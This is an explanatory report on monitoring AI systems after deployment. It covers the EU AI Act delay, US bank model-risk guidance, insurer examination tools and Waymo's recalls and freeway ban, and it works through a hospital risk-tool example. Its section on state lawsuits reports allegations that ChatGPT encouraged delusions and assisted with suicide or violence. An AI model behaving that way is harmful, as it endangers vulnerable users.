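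*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments on an independent information site, counts 11 changes and calls it misleading to say simply that the Act was delayed. The amendments withdrew nothing that was already in force. They also banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes material depicting child sexual abuse. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

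Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists two other changes that could help oversight. One gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, and the other widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. An organisation can't check whether a system has become less accurate for one ethnic group if it isn't allowed to record who belongs to that group.

The postponement delays monitoring by 16 months and will also leave more systems exempt. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design, and more will be on the market by December 2027 than in August 2026. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to leave old products unchanged, even if customers would benefit from a better version.

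There was a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards on how vendors should comply were behind schedule. Rules that nobody knows how to follow may produce a lot of paperwork and little monitoring. But a hospital or bank can compare last month's predictions with what happened without a European standard.

### What US bank supervisors expect

US banks have had guidance on models in use for much longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a document usually called SR 11-7. It asked banks to check each model's design, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. Banks were to review every model, including those they had bought, at least once a year. The reviewers were to be independent of the people who built the model and have enough influence to get it changed.

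The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps many of the old ideas. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model and uses it before validating it, the bank should tell the people who rely on it about its limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. When results depart meaningfully from expectations, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

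A bank that buys a model is supposed to understand its design and the data behind it, although the vendor may keep the code secret. The bank should also measure how well the model performs in its own business. Its own staff or an outside firm can do the validation. A hospital that followed the same advice would have tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on its own patients before relying on the alerts.

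The revision is looser in other ways. It drops the minimum of one review a year, and the timing now depends on the model's purpose, how often the model changes and what data the bank has. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

That sentence changes less than it seems to, because the agencies had already adopted general rules in 2021 under which guidance is not binding. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management, but an examiner now has to connect a neglected model with one of those before criticising the bank. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the agencies also withdrew two examiner manuals, one on credit scoring models and one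 on model risk in general.

The biggest gap is that a footnote excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI (software that takes actions by itself) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A language model that summarises loan files for a bank's lending officer is therefore not covered, although the credit scorecard used by the same officer is. Under the footnote, banks should let their existing risk management practices guide them. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

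### Does the banks' practice work?

Banks have a large advantage over most hospitals in checking a model's predictions because they have more cases. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans a month and its model predicts that 2% will default within a year. The bank should then expect about 200 defaults from each month's loans, with a standard deviation of 14. If the real rate rises to 3%, there will be about 300, far too many to be chance.

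The bank has to wait until the next January to learn the full result for January's loans. If it keeps lending at the same pace in the meantime, it makes another 120,000 loans with a model that underestimates their risk, and about 1,200 more of them default than the model predicted. Early missed payments give some warning, and the population stability index may too if the mix of applicants has changed.

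The bank also never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as a hospital rarely learns about the cases a screening tool missed. A model that has become too strict about some group of borrowers can stay that way for years.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether revalidation catches these problems, because banks' validation reports and most examiners' findings are confidential. A 2020 Bank of England survey provides a little encouraging evidence. About a third of banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models, which they could hardly have known without some monitoring.

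In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model of how much a trading portfolio might lose in a day, which roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's own model reviewers had approved it, although it ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The portfolio went on to lose about $6 billion. The model made the position look safer while traders were enlarging it, though it did not cause the loss. In a report the following year, the bank said the reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly and may have missed flaws as a result.

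Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that when the bank's interest rate model showed a breach of its risk limits in 2022, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. This lowered the reported risk, but the bank's investments were as exposed as before.

Both banks had formal procedures for models, and in each case a change to the model gave senior people the answer they wanted. Cases in which reviewers blocked such a change rarely become public, so we can't tell from two disasters how often the system fails, but we can see where it is weak. Annual reviews with written limits are probably good at finding slow drift, which nobody has a motive to defend, but they seem much less reliable when an executive wants a new version approved quickly.

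Banks are still well ahead of many hospitals. A large bank normally has a list of its models, someone other than the builder to check each one, and a record of what the last check found. Banks had a reason to keep those records because examiners asked for them, and the 2026 revision weakens that reason.

### Questions for insurers

Each US state regulates its own insurers, and the states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have since issued in some form. In the bulletin, the NAIC asks every insurer to have a written programme for its AI systems, including tests for model drift and checks on vendors, and reminds insurers that laws against unfair discrimination and unfair claims handling apply when software makes the decision.

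The bulletin sets no deadline for reporting failures and does not require approval of updates. Pricing is different, because many states review insurers' rates. Until recently, examiners had no standard way to check whether an insurer was following its programme.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has been testing its *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*, four sets of questions that help examiners decide how deeply to investigate a company's use of AI. The sets cover, in order, how much AI the company uses, how it governs that AI, which systems carry the most risk and what data they use. According to the law firm Fenwick, twelve states took part in a pilot from March to September 2026, and the questions are optional additions to existing examinations.

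Trade groups heavily criticized the pilot before it began, according to Hilton (2025) in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to treat a request as effectively an early examination, since their answers may influence where regulators look next. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* reports that a revised version was due out for comment in September.

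The main weakness is that each company decides which of its systems the questions about high-risk systems apply to. Regulators may ask how it decided, but they first have to suspect that something is missing. An insurer that sees its software the way Cigna sees PxDx might leave it off the list in good faith.

An examiner could avoid disputes over what counts as an algorithm by asking about decisions instead: how many claims the company denied last month, how many doctors signed the denials, and how many hours they spent on them. Those three numbers would have revealed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews.

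The tool still has an advantage over most other measures in this area because regulators can use it before anyone complains. It should also make some insurers compile their first complete list of the AI they use.

### Waymo's permit

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a company with ordinary-sized vehicles must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operation in bad weather when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), doesn't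 approve cars before sale, but it investigates defects and oversees recalls, which Waymo usually carries out by updating its software.

Waymo owns every copy of its product and can read all the logs. Its recent recalls show that this access helps it find problems, but that it can still miss some.

| Fault | Cars | First event | Limits on service | Software fix completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 17 November 2025 |
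| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | April, and again on 19 May | 29 June 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | 11 November in California, then nationwide | None by 30 November |

The school bus fault in Waymo's cars came from an update. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now conclude that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while children might be crossing. Reviewers would not have found this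 fault when approving the old feature, or by testing the new prediction method alone.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. The repair reached the last car 56 days later. That is quick compared with a hospital that measures sensitivity once a year, but police issued 12 citations in the meantime.

The repair did not end the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether it had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said that every affected car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The repair could still have partly worked, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and nearly a year has passed since the repair. If incidents had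 continued at the same rate, about 85% would have come after the repair. If the repair had halved the rate, about 75% would have. To find out whether the repair reduced the rate, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day the company changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from roads where this might happen again. Waymo responded quickly because it did not wait for new software. A hospital could similarly tell staff not to use a faulty tool for dialysis patients while the vendor works on a repair.

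In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted its freeway driving both times. It began installing a fix on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

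The problem had returned by autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the department cited the restrictions and corrective measures that had followed the May incidents. The ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. It covers both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), but the company can still operate on city streets. Days after the order,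 Waymo also stopped freeway rides outside California, where the order had no force. It was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo then filed two more recalls. One covers the closed lanes, a problem for which Waymo had no final repair by the end of November. The other covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo completed that repair on 6 November, before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

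### A safe average and a dangerous exception

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company found 82% fewer crashes with injuries in an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November. These are the company's own comparisons, but the difference is large and the mileage is high.

It also says that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. That is true of all 11 incidents in the autumn, but it proves little, because even if each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time. Because none of the incidents ended in a crash, they don't appear in the crash statistics. Similarly, the imaginary risk tool's overall sensitivity hid its failure among dialysis patients.

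A reasonable objection to the ban is that if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to an ordinary taxi or drive themselves may be in more danger. The DMV's case is that the closures contain workers on foot, who rely on the cones to keep traffic out and don't benefit from a passenger's faster trip. The department had also seen one repair fail.

Restricting the service only on freeways is a sensible answer to both arguments, since the service can keep running where there is no evidence of this problem. US health regulators and hospitals would benefit from more powers to impose partial restrictions like this.

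The comparison with health care has limits, though. Waymo is both the vendor and the deploying organisation, and its failures happen in public, where a school bus camera can record them. There is no equivalent record of a missed case of sepsis.

### ChatGPT and the attorneys general

No US regulator had to approve ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022. Some of the questions an approval might have raised are now before the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them.

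OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

A lawsuit is a poor substitute for monitoring. Florida's came more than three and a half years after the launch. A company seeking approval also has to supply evidence that its product is acceptable, whereas in court the state has to prove that the company broke the law. That can take a long time, as the patients suing UnitedHealth have found. But a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that no voluntary safety report would include, such as records of what its testers warned about and who overruled them.

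It is also hard to tell from individual tragedies whether the chatbot made things worse. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million or so weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have come to harm without ChatGPT, and it may have helped others. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how it answered a large random sample of these people and how its answers changed with each update. OpenAI has such records and published its estimate voluntarily.

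Lawmakers have started to add duties. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. That number could rise because the chatbot got better at spotting distress or because more users were distressed, so it will be hard to interpret on its own. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Omnibus left that duty in place.

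### Are regulators asking harder questions?

People who sell or advise on AI governance often say that regulators are asking harder questions about systems in use, and in some places they are. In April 2026 California gained the power to restrict part of a driverless service, and it used that power in November. NHTSA is asking whether a repair worked, which is a better question than whether the company made one. Insurance examiners in 12 states have tried out detailed questions about AI.

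Elsewhere, rules have been delayed or relaxed. The EU has postponed its general duty to monitor high-risk systems. US bank supervisors have dropped the annual review and left generative AI out of their guidance. The FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules against some software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

Most of the tougher action followed an event that outsiders could see, such as a car among construction workers or a death after a long conversation with a chatbot. Most of the measures that have been delayed or loosened would make organisations look for failures nobody has noticed yet. The insurance pilot is the main exception, and it was small and voluntary.

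The EU has postponed these obligations, not repealed them, and the dates in the amended Act are firm unless it changes them again. A European lender that scores loan applicants with AI can therefore expect questions about its monitoring from December 2027. A US hospital may never face such questions about a slowly failing risk tool that is exempt from FDA rules.

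## What a year of oversight involves, worked through with numbers

A hospital can easily face model drift, a vendor update and reviewer fatigue in the same year, and each can hide the others. The example below shows how, using the imaginary risk tool and invented numbers.

### Twelve invented months

At launch the tool works as approved. Each month it scores 10,000 patients, raises 1,350 alerts and misses 100 of the 500 patients who have the event. A nurse spends 3 minutes on each alert and then either acts on it or overrides it. Reviewing all the alerts takes about 68 hours a month. Suppose the nurses override 90% of the false alerts and none of the correct ones.

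In month 4 the hospital redesigns an admission form and drops a field that records whether the patient is confused. Nobody remembers that the tool uses this field. The tool now treats every patient as clear-headed, and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%.

In month 7 the vendor lowers the alert threshold for all its customers, and specificity falls from 90% to 85%. A lower threshold normally catches more real cases, but in this example the patients the hospital is missing still score well below the new threshold.

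Reviewing 1,775 alerts at 3 minutes each would take 89 hours, but the nurses still have the original 68, which leaves 2 minutes 17 seconds per alert. By month 9 they override only 60% of the false alerts.

| Per month | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients missed | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Alerts | 1,350 | 1,300 | 1,775 | 1,775 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 27% | 20% | 20% |
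| Hours needed at 3 minutes each | 68 | 65 | 89 | 89 |
| Alerts overridden | 855 (63%) | 855 (66%) | 1,283 (72%) | 855 (48%) |
| False alerts acted on | 95 | 95 | 142 | 570 |

By the end of the year the missing field has led to 450 extra missed patients.

### How the faults hide one another

The fault in month 4 reduces alerts by 50, which makes the nurses' work slightly lighter, so they have no reason to complain. A drop at least that large happens by chance about one month in 14.

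The fault in month 7 is much easier to notice. Suppose the nurses protest, the IT staff trace the extra alerts to the new threshold, and the vendor restores the old one. Alerts fall back to 1,300, close to the number at launch, and everyone reasonably assumes the problem is fixed, but the tool still misses 150 patients a month. If the lower threshold had caught 50 more patients, the missing field would have been even harder to find, because sensitivity would have returned to 80%.

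Month 9 is the most misleading. There are 855 overrides, the same number as at launch, but the override rate drops from 72% to 48%. A manager who looked only at the rate could easily think the alerts had improved.

A hard winter could produce almost the same figures even if nothing were wrong. If 1,107 patients had the event instead of 500, a tool working as approved would raise 886 correct alerts and 889 false ones, again 1,775 in total. Nurses as careful as those in month 1 would override 800 of them, or 45%.

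Outcomes alone don't always show which explanation is right, because treatment may have prevented the event an alert predicted. Somebody has to read the patient's record as it stood when the alert went out and judge whether the alert deserved a response, without knowing what the nurse decided. If a senior clinician does this for a random sample of 50 alerts nurses acted on, about 10 will prove false in month 1 and about 31 in month 9. In the hard winter, the number would be about 5.

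The same idea works for AI that writes text. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, an October 2026 proposal for AI-assisted hospital records, suggests sampling finished records and having a clinician or documentation specialist mark each factual statement as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. If the share of unsupported statements passed a preset limit, the hospital would review the tool's settings, narrow its use or pause it. Periodically testing the reviewers without AI would show whether they can still judge a record independently.

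### Which check finds which fault

| Check | Missing field (month 4) | New threshold (month 7) | Tired reviewers (month 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of missing inputs | First day | No | No |
| Weekly count of alerts | No | First week | No |
| Fixed test set, run after each update | No | Day of the test | No |
| Outcomes compared with the launch baseline | Month 5 | Month 8 | Unreliable |
| Audit of 50 alerts acted on | No | Weak sign | Month 9 |
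| Planted false alerts | No | No | Month 9 |
| Approval that expires every six months | End of month 6 | End of month 12 | End of month 12 |

The table assumes that outcomes are known within a month, and that nobody renews an approval without fresh measurements.

No single check finds all three faults promptly. The fixed test set misses the first fault because its stored records still contain the old field. The audit of alerts cannot find missed patients, because they had no alert. Auditing a random 50 patients without alerts would help little, since they would include fewer than one missed case on average.

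A hospital that first measured sensitivity in month 5 would find 70% and, with no baseline from launch, might think that was normal for the tool.

Once the hospital has built these checks, running them might take 24 hours a month: 4 for the logs and counts, 8 for matching scores to outcomes, 8 for the audit and 4 for planted alerts. These are guesses, and another hospital's figures could be several times higher. For comparison, the new threshold alone adds 24 hours a month to the nurses' work.

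### Approvals that expire or reopen

An expiry date is the slowest check in the table, but it requires the committee to measure the tool again and decide whether to keep it, even if nobody suspects a problem. It works only if missing the date has consequences. Switching off a clinical tool as soon as the date is missed could harm patients, so the rule might allow one short extension and then require a named executive to sign for continued use.

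Eva Erpenbach, who founded an institute on governance and human-AI systems, argues in *Board Oversight of AI* (July 2026), a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, that company boards should treat major model updates, changes of provider and new links to other software as possible reasons to reopen an approval early. She also recommends a periodic "functional continuity review" to check that the system still influences the same decision, at the same risk, as when it was approved.

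The second idea covers a change that every other check in the example would miss. Suppose that in month 10 the hospital's bed managers start using the tool's scores to decide who can leave intensive care. The model, its inputs, its threshold and the nurses' alerts have not changed. But the hospital approved the scores for sending a nurse to a patient's bedside. A low score now moves a patient to a ward with fewer staff, and the tool gives low scores to confused patients. Erpenbach's own example is a model that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank them.

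She argues without data and leaves out the difficult part, which is defining a major update. If every update counted, a vendor that changes its product weekly would reopen the approval 52 times a year, and a committee that met so often would soon approve by habit. A hospital could let routine updates through if they pass the fixed test set, and convene the committee only for a failed test, a new use or a new group of patients.

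The people who redesigned the form in month 4 were not changing an AI system, so they would not have thought of any rule about AI updates. The hospital needs a list of the fields that each tool reads, and whoever edits a form needs to check that list.

### What real programmes have caught

The Mayo Clinic's radiology department has published one of the fullest accounts of routine monitoring. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that the department built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week in total. Software emails the IT staff about technical failures every day. The team looks at usage, failures and changes in the data every week, and a steering committee requires a yearly review of each algorithm.

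Two of the faults they found resemble the missing field. One algorithm, which traces nerve fibres in the brain, stopped running because somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan and the software no longer recognised it. Another, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped after a change in the surrounding technical systems. In both cases the weekly count of runs fell to zero. Staff repaired the first algorithm. They retired the second because another model already did the same job. Before the department began monitoring widely in 2024, it often learned of such faults from radiologists whose results had not arrived.

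A third fault, in an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, took longer to explain. The algorithm failed more and more often during 2024, but staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. The pattern became clear only in the annual review, which found that new scanners were producing images too large for the algorithm to process. When it failed, specialists had to outline the arteries themselves, and the median wait for a result rose from 19 minutes to 44. This is good evidence for a compulsory yearly review even where daily and weekly checks exist.

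In most of these cases, an algorithm produced no output, which is easier to notice than a wrong answer. Cook and colleagues give no figures for staffing or cost.

At UW Health in Wisconsin, the problem was the quality of the output. In *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) followed 20 clinicians who used an AI product from Abridge to draft notes from recorded visits. (At least one of the researchers works for Abridge.) The hospital removed a list of the patient's diagnoses from its template to simplify the notes, and the accuracy of the diagnosis codes, which insurers use to decide what to pay, fell from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered to 80% after the hospital restored the list and retrained its staff.

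People found this problem by reading 797 visit records. The hospital also had an automated check that tracked how much clinicians used the tool, how long they spent on notes, and how much they worked outside normal hours. All three measures moved in the wrong direction, but by amounts that could be due to chance. A hospital that relied on those measures alone would probably have missed that more than half of its coding was wrong.

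Professional coders spent 598 hours on manual review during the project. UW Health judged this much review unsustainable for a larger group, so it built a language model to do it. The model's compliance scores correlated closely with the coders' (0.97), but it found only about two thirds of the individual codes that they did.

### What the checks cost

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, give unusually detailed costs for a fixed test set. Several of them work for Canvas Medical, which makes the assistant they tested. It turns recorded visits into chart entries. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing scoring criteria for 823 cases. At the paper's estimate of about $29.50 for each set of criteria, their time was worth roughly $92,000. After that, each new version cost about $3,600 to test,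 almost all of it for computing.

Most of the cost therefore comes before the first test, so a customer that tests once a year gets much less for its money than a vendor that tests before every release. That is a reason for vendors to build and share such sets. But a customer would still want some cases of its own, because a vendor that keeps improving its product against the same 823 cases may make it unusually good at those cases.

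Median test scores stayed near 84% through four versions in which the company changed its instructions and software, then jumped to 95% when it moved to newer underlying models. A drop of that size after a model update would have been just as sudden.

The numbers are smaller for an ordinary predictive model, but the work can still take months. At Stanford, an audit of two models for reliability and fairness took 115 hours over eight to ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. That is less than four hours a week, so most of the delay must have come from something other than the workload. The same article describes a model that the University of Pennsylvania's health system uses to predict cancer patients' risk of death and remind doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes. A routine check found that the model had become 7 percentage points worse during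 the pandemic, and the study's lead author said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

Nobody can yet say what oversight should cost a typical hospital. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, looked for cost figures that would transfer from one hospital to another and found none. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which only 57% reported operating costs, and an evaluation that leaves out the cost of monitoring makes a tool look cheaper than it is.

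Oversight can also save money by ending a project. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched an information chatbot in December 2023. Departments had to keep its content up to date on top of their other work, and the hospital paid for licences, secure hosting and support. Few people used it, and it overlapped with other systems. After a review of costs and benefits, the hospital shut it down in February 2025.

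### Certificates for hospitals and radiology departments

US hospitals can now get outside recognition for this work. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The guidance covers monitoring and the reporting of safety events, among other things. It is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues stress in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. In June 2026 the commission added a voluntary certificate, as Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports.

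To earn the Joint Commission's certification, a hospital must show that it has governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff training in place. The commission does not assess individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore still have a tool that misses 150 patients a month. The certification may help most by giving staff an argument for a monitoring budget.

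Radiology has more detailed guidance. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, written with a society for imaging informatics. Under the parameter, each site should list its AI tools and their versions, test them locally before use, watch for drift and set rules for when to stop using them. Sites that follow such practices can earn the ARCH-AI designation. The college hopes to replace this with formal accreditation in "approximately 2027", according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. It needed a practice parameter before it could do so, and now has one, but its council still has to approve the programme.

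The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' written reports and shows each site how its tools perform against national figures. It covers a dozen uses, including detecting bleeding in the brain and blood clots in the lungs. It has the same weakness described in month 9. If radiologists begin to defer to an AI, their reports will agree with it more often, and the registry will record this as an improvement. A site could guard against this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without the AI.

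### How little has been published

Two reviews from 2026 show how little research there is. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and found 1,214 records, about half of them duplicates. Only 18 studies met the review's broad criteria, which allowed silent trials, tests of monitoring methods and studies of governance. Fewer still reported on monitoring a tool in live use. Those studies, which include the Mayo Clinic's account, came mainly from radiology and from rich countries.

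The other review, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, has the same first author and covers earlier reviews. In the most telling of these, from 2024, Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI, but only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three discussed how to monitor fairness, and one of those had put its method into practice.

The 18 studies understate how much monitoring hospitals do, because El Arab and colleagues left out preprints and hospitals' own reports, and most hospitals have little reason to publish a dashboard. More seriously, hardly anyone has compared hospitals or wards with and without monitoring. The Mayo and Wisconsin accounts show that checks can find faults, but not how many patients were better off or which checks were worth their cost.

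### Can a small hospital afford it?

Even large health systems struggle to pay for monitoring. *AI Monitoring*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's summary of discussions it convened among health care leaders, concludes that most systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring, and that most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. KFF Health News quotes Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, as saying he knew of no US health system able to validate an AI algorithm in use.

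A hospital's size affects some checks more than others. Suppose the risk tool runs in a hospital with a tenth as many patients, so that only 50 a month have the event. When sensitivity falls to 70%, a monthly control chart has about a 14% chance of raising an alarm each month, so the hospital would wait seven months for one on average. The log of missing inputs would still show the problem on the first day, because the field is blank for every patient. The count of alerts would probably reveal the new threshold within a month.

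A small hospital should therefore start with checks that need few cases: a list of tools and versions, a log of missing inputs, a count of alerts and an expiry date. It could leave measuring accuracy to the vendor or to a monitor shared with other hospitals. Luis and colleagues tested a shared monitor and say that its costs and staffing requirements still need study. IHI's advice to monitor high-risk tools more closely than low-risk ones also helps, since a tool that schedules appointments may need little more than an address for complaints.

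If a hospital can't manage even the short list for a tool that affects urgent care, it probably shouldn't run the tool, because without monitoring nobody there would know whether the tool was helping. This will seem harsh to a rural hospital that is short of nurses and hopes AI will help, and the tool might do good there even without monitoring.

### When monitoring becomes paperwork

Monitoring can become the kind of routine it is supposed to expose. In month 9 of the example, the hospital could truthfully report to its board that the software ran without interruption, that nurses reviewed every alert, and that they overrode fewer than before.

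AI systems produce large amounts of such data just by running. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when these data can support a claim about how well a system works. In the example, the 8-hour audit of 50 alerts can show whether nurses judged the alerts correctly, which the review log cannot.

Yearly checks can become a formality too. In an interview study, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), an informatics chief at a major academic centre recalled that some years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The centre started by checking each model at least once a year and now wants something more refined. Yearly checks were an improvement, but the missing field could still have gone unnoticed for up to twelve months.

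To reduce the risk of monitoring that leads to no action, the hospital can write down in advance what value of each dashboard figure would make it act, and who would do so. It can drop any figure for which nobody can name such a value. It can also test the arrangement by having staff remove one input from a copy of the data feed, without telling the monitoring team, and time how long the tool's owner takes to call.
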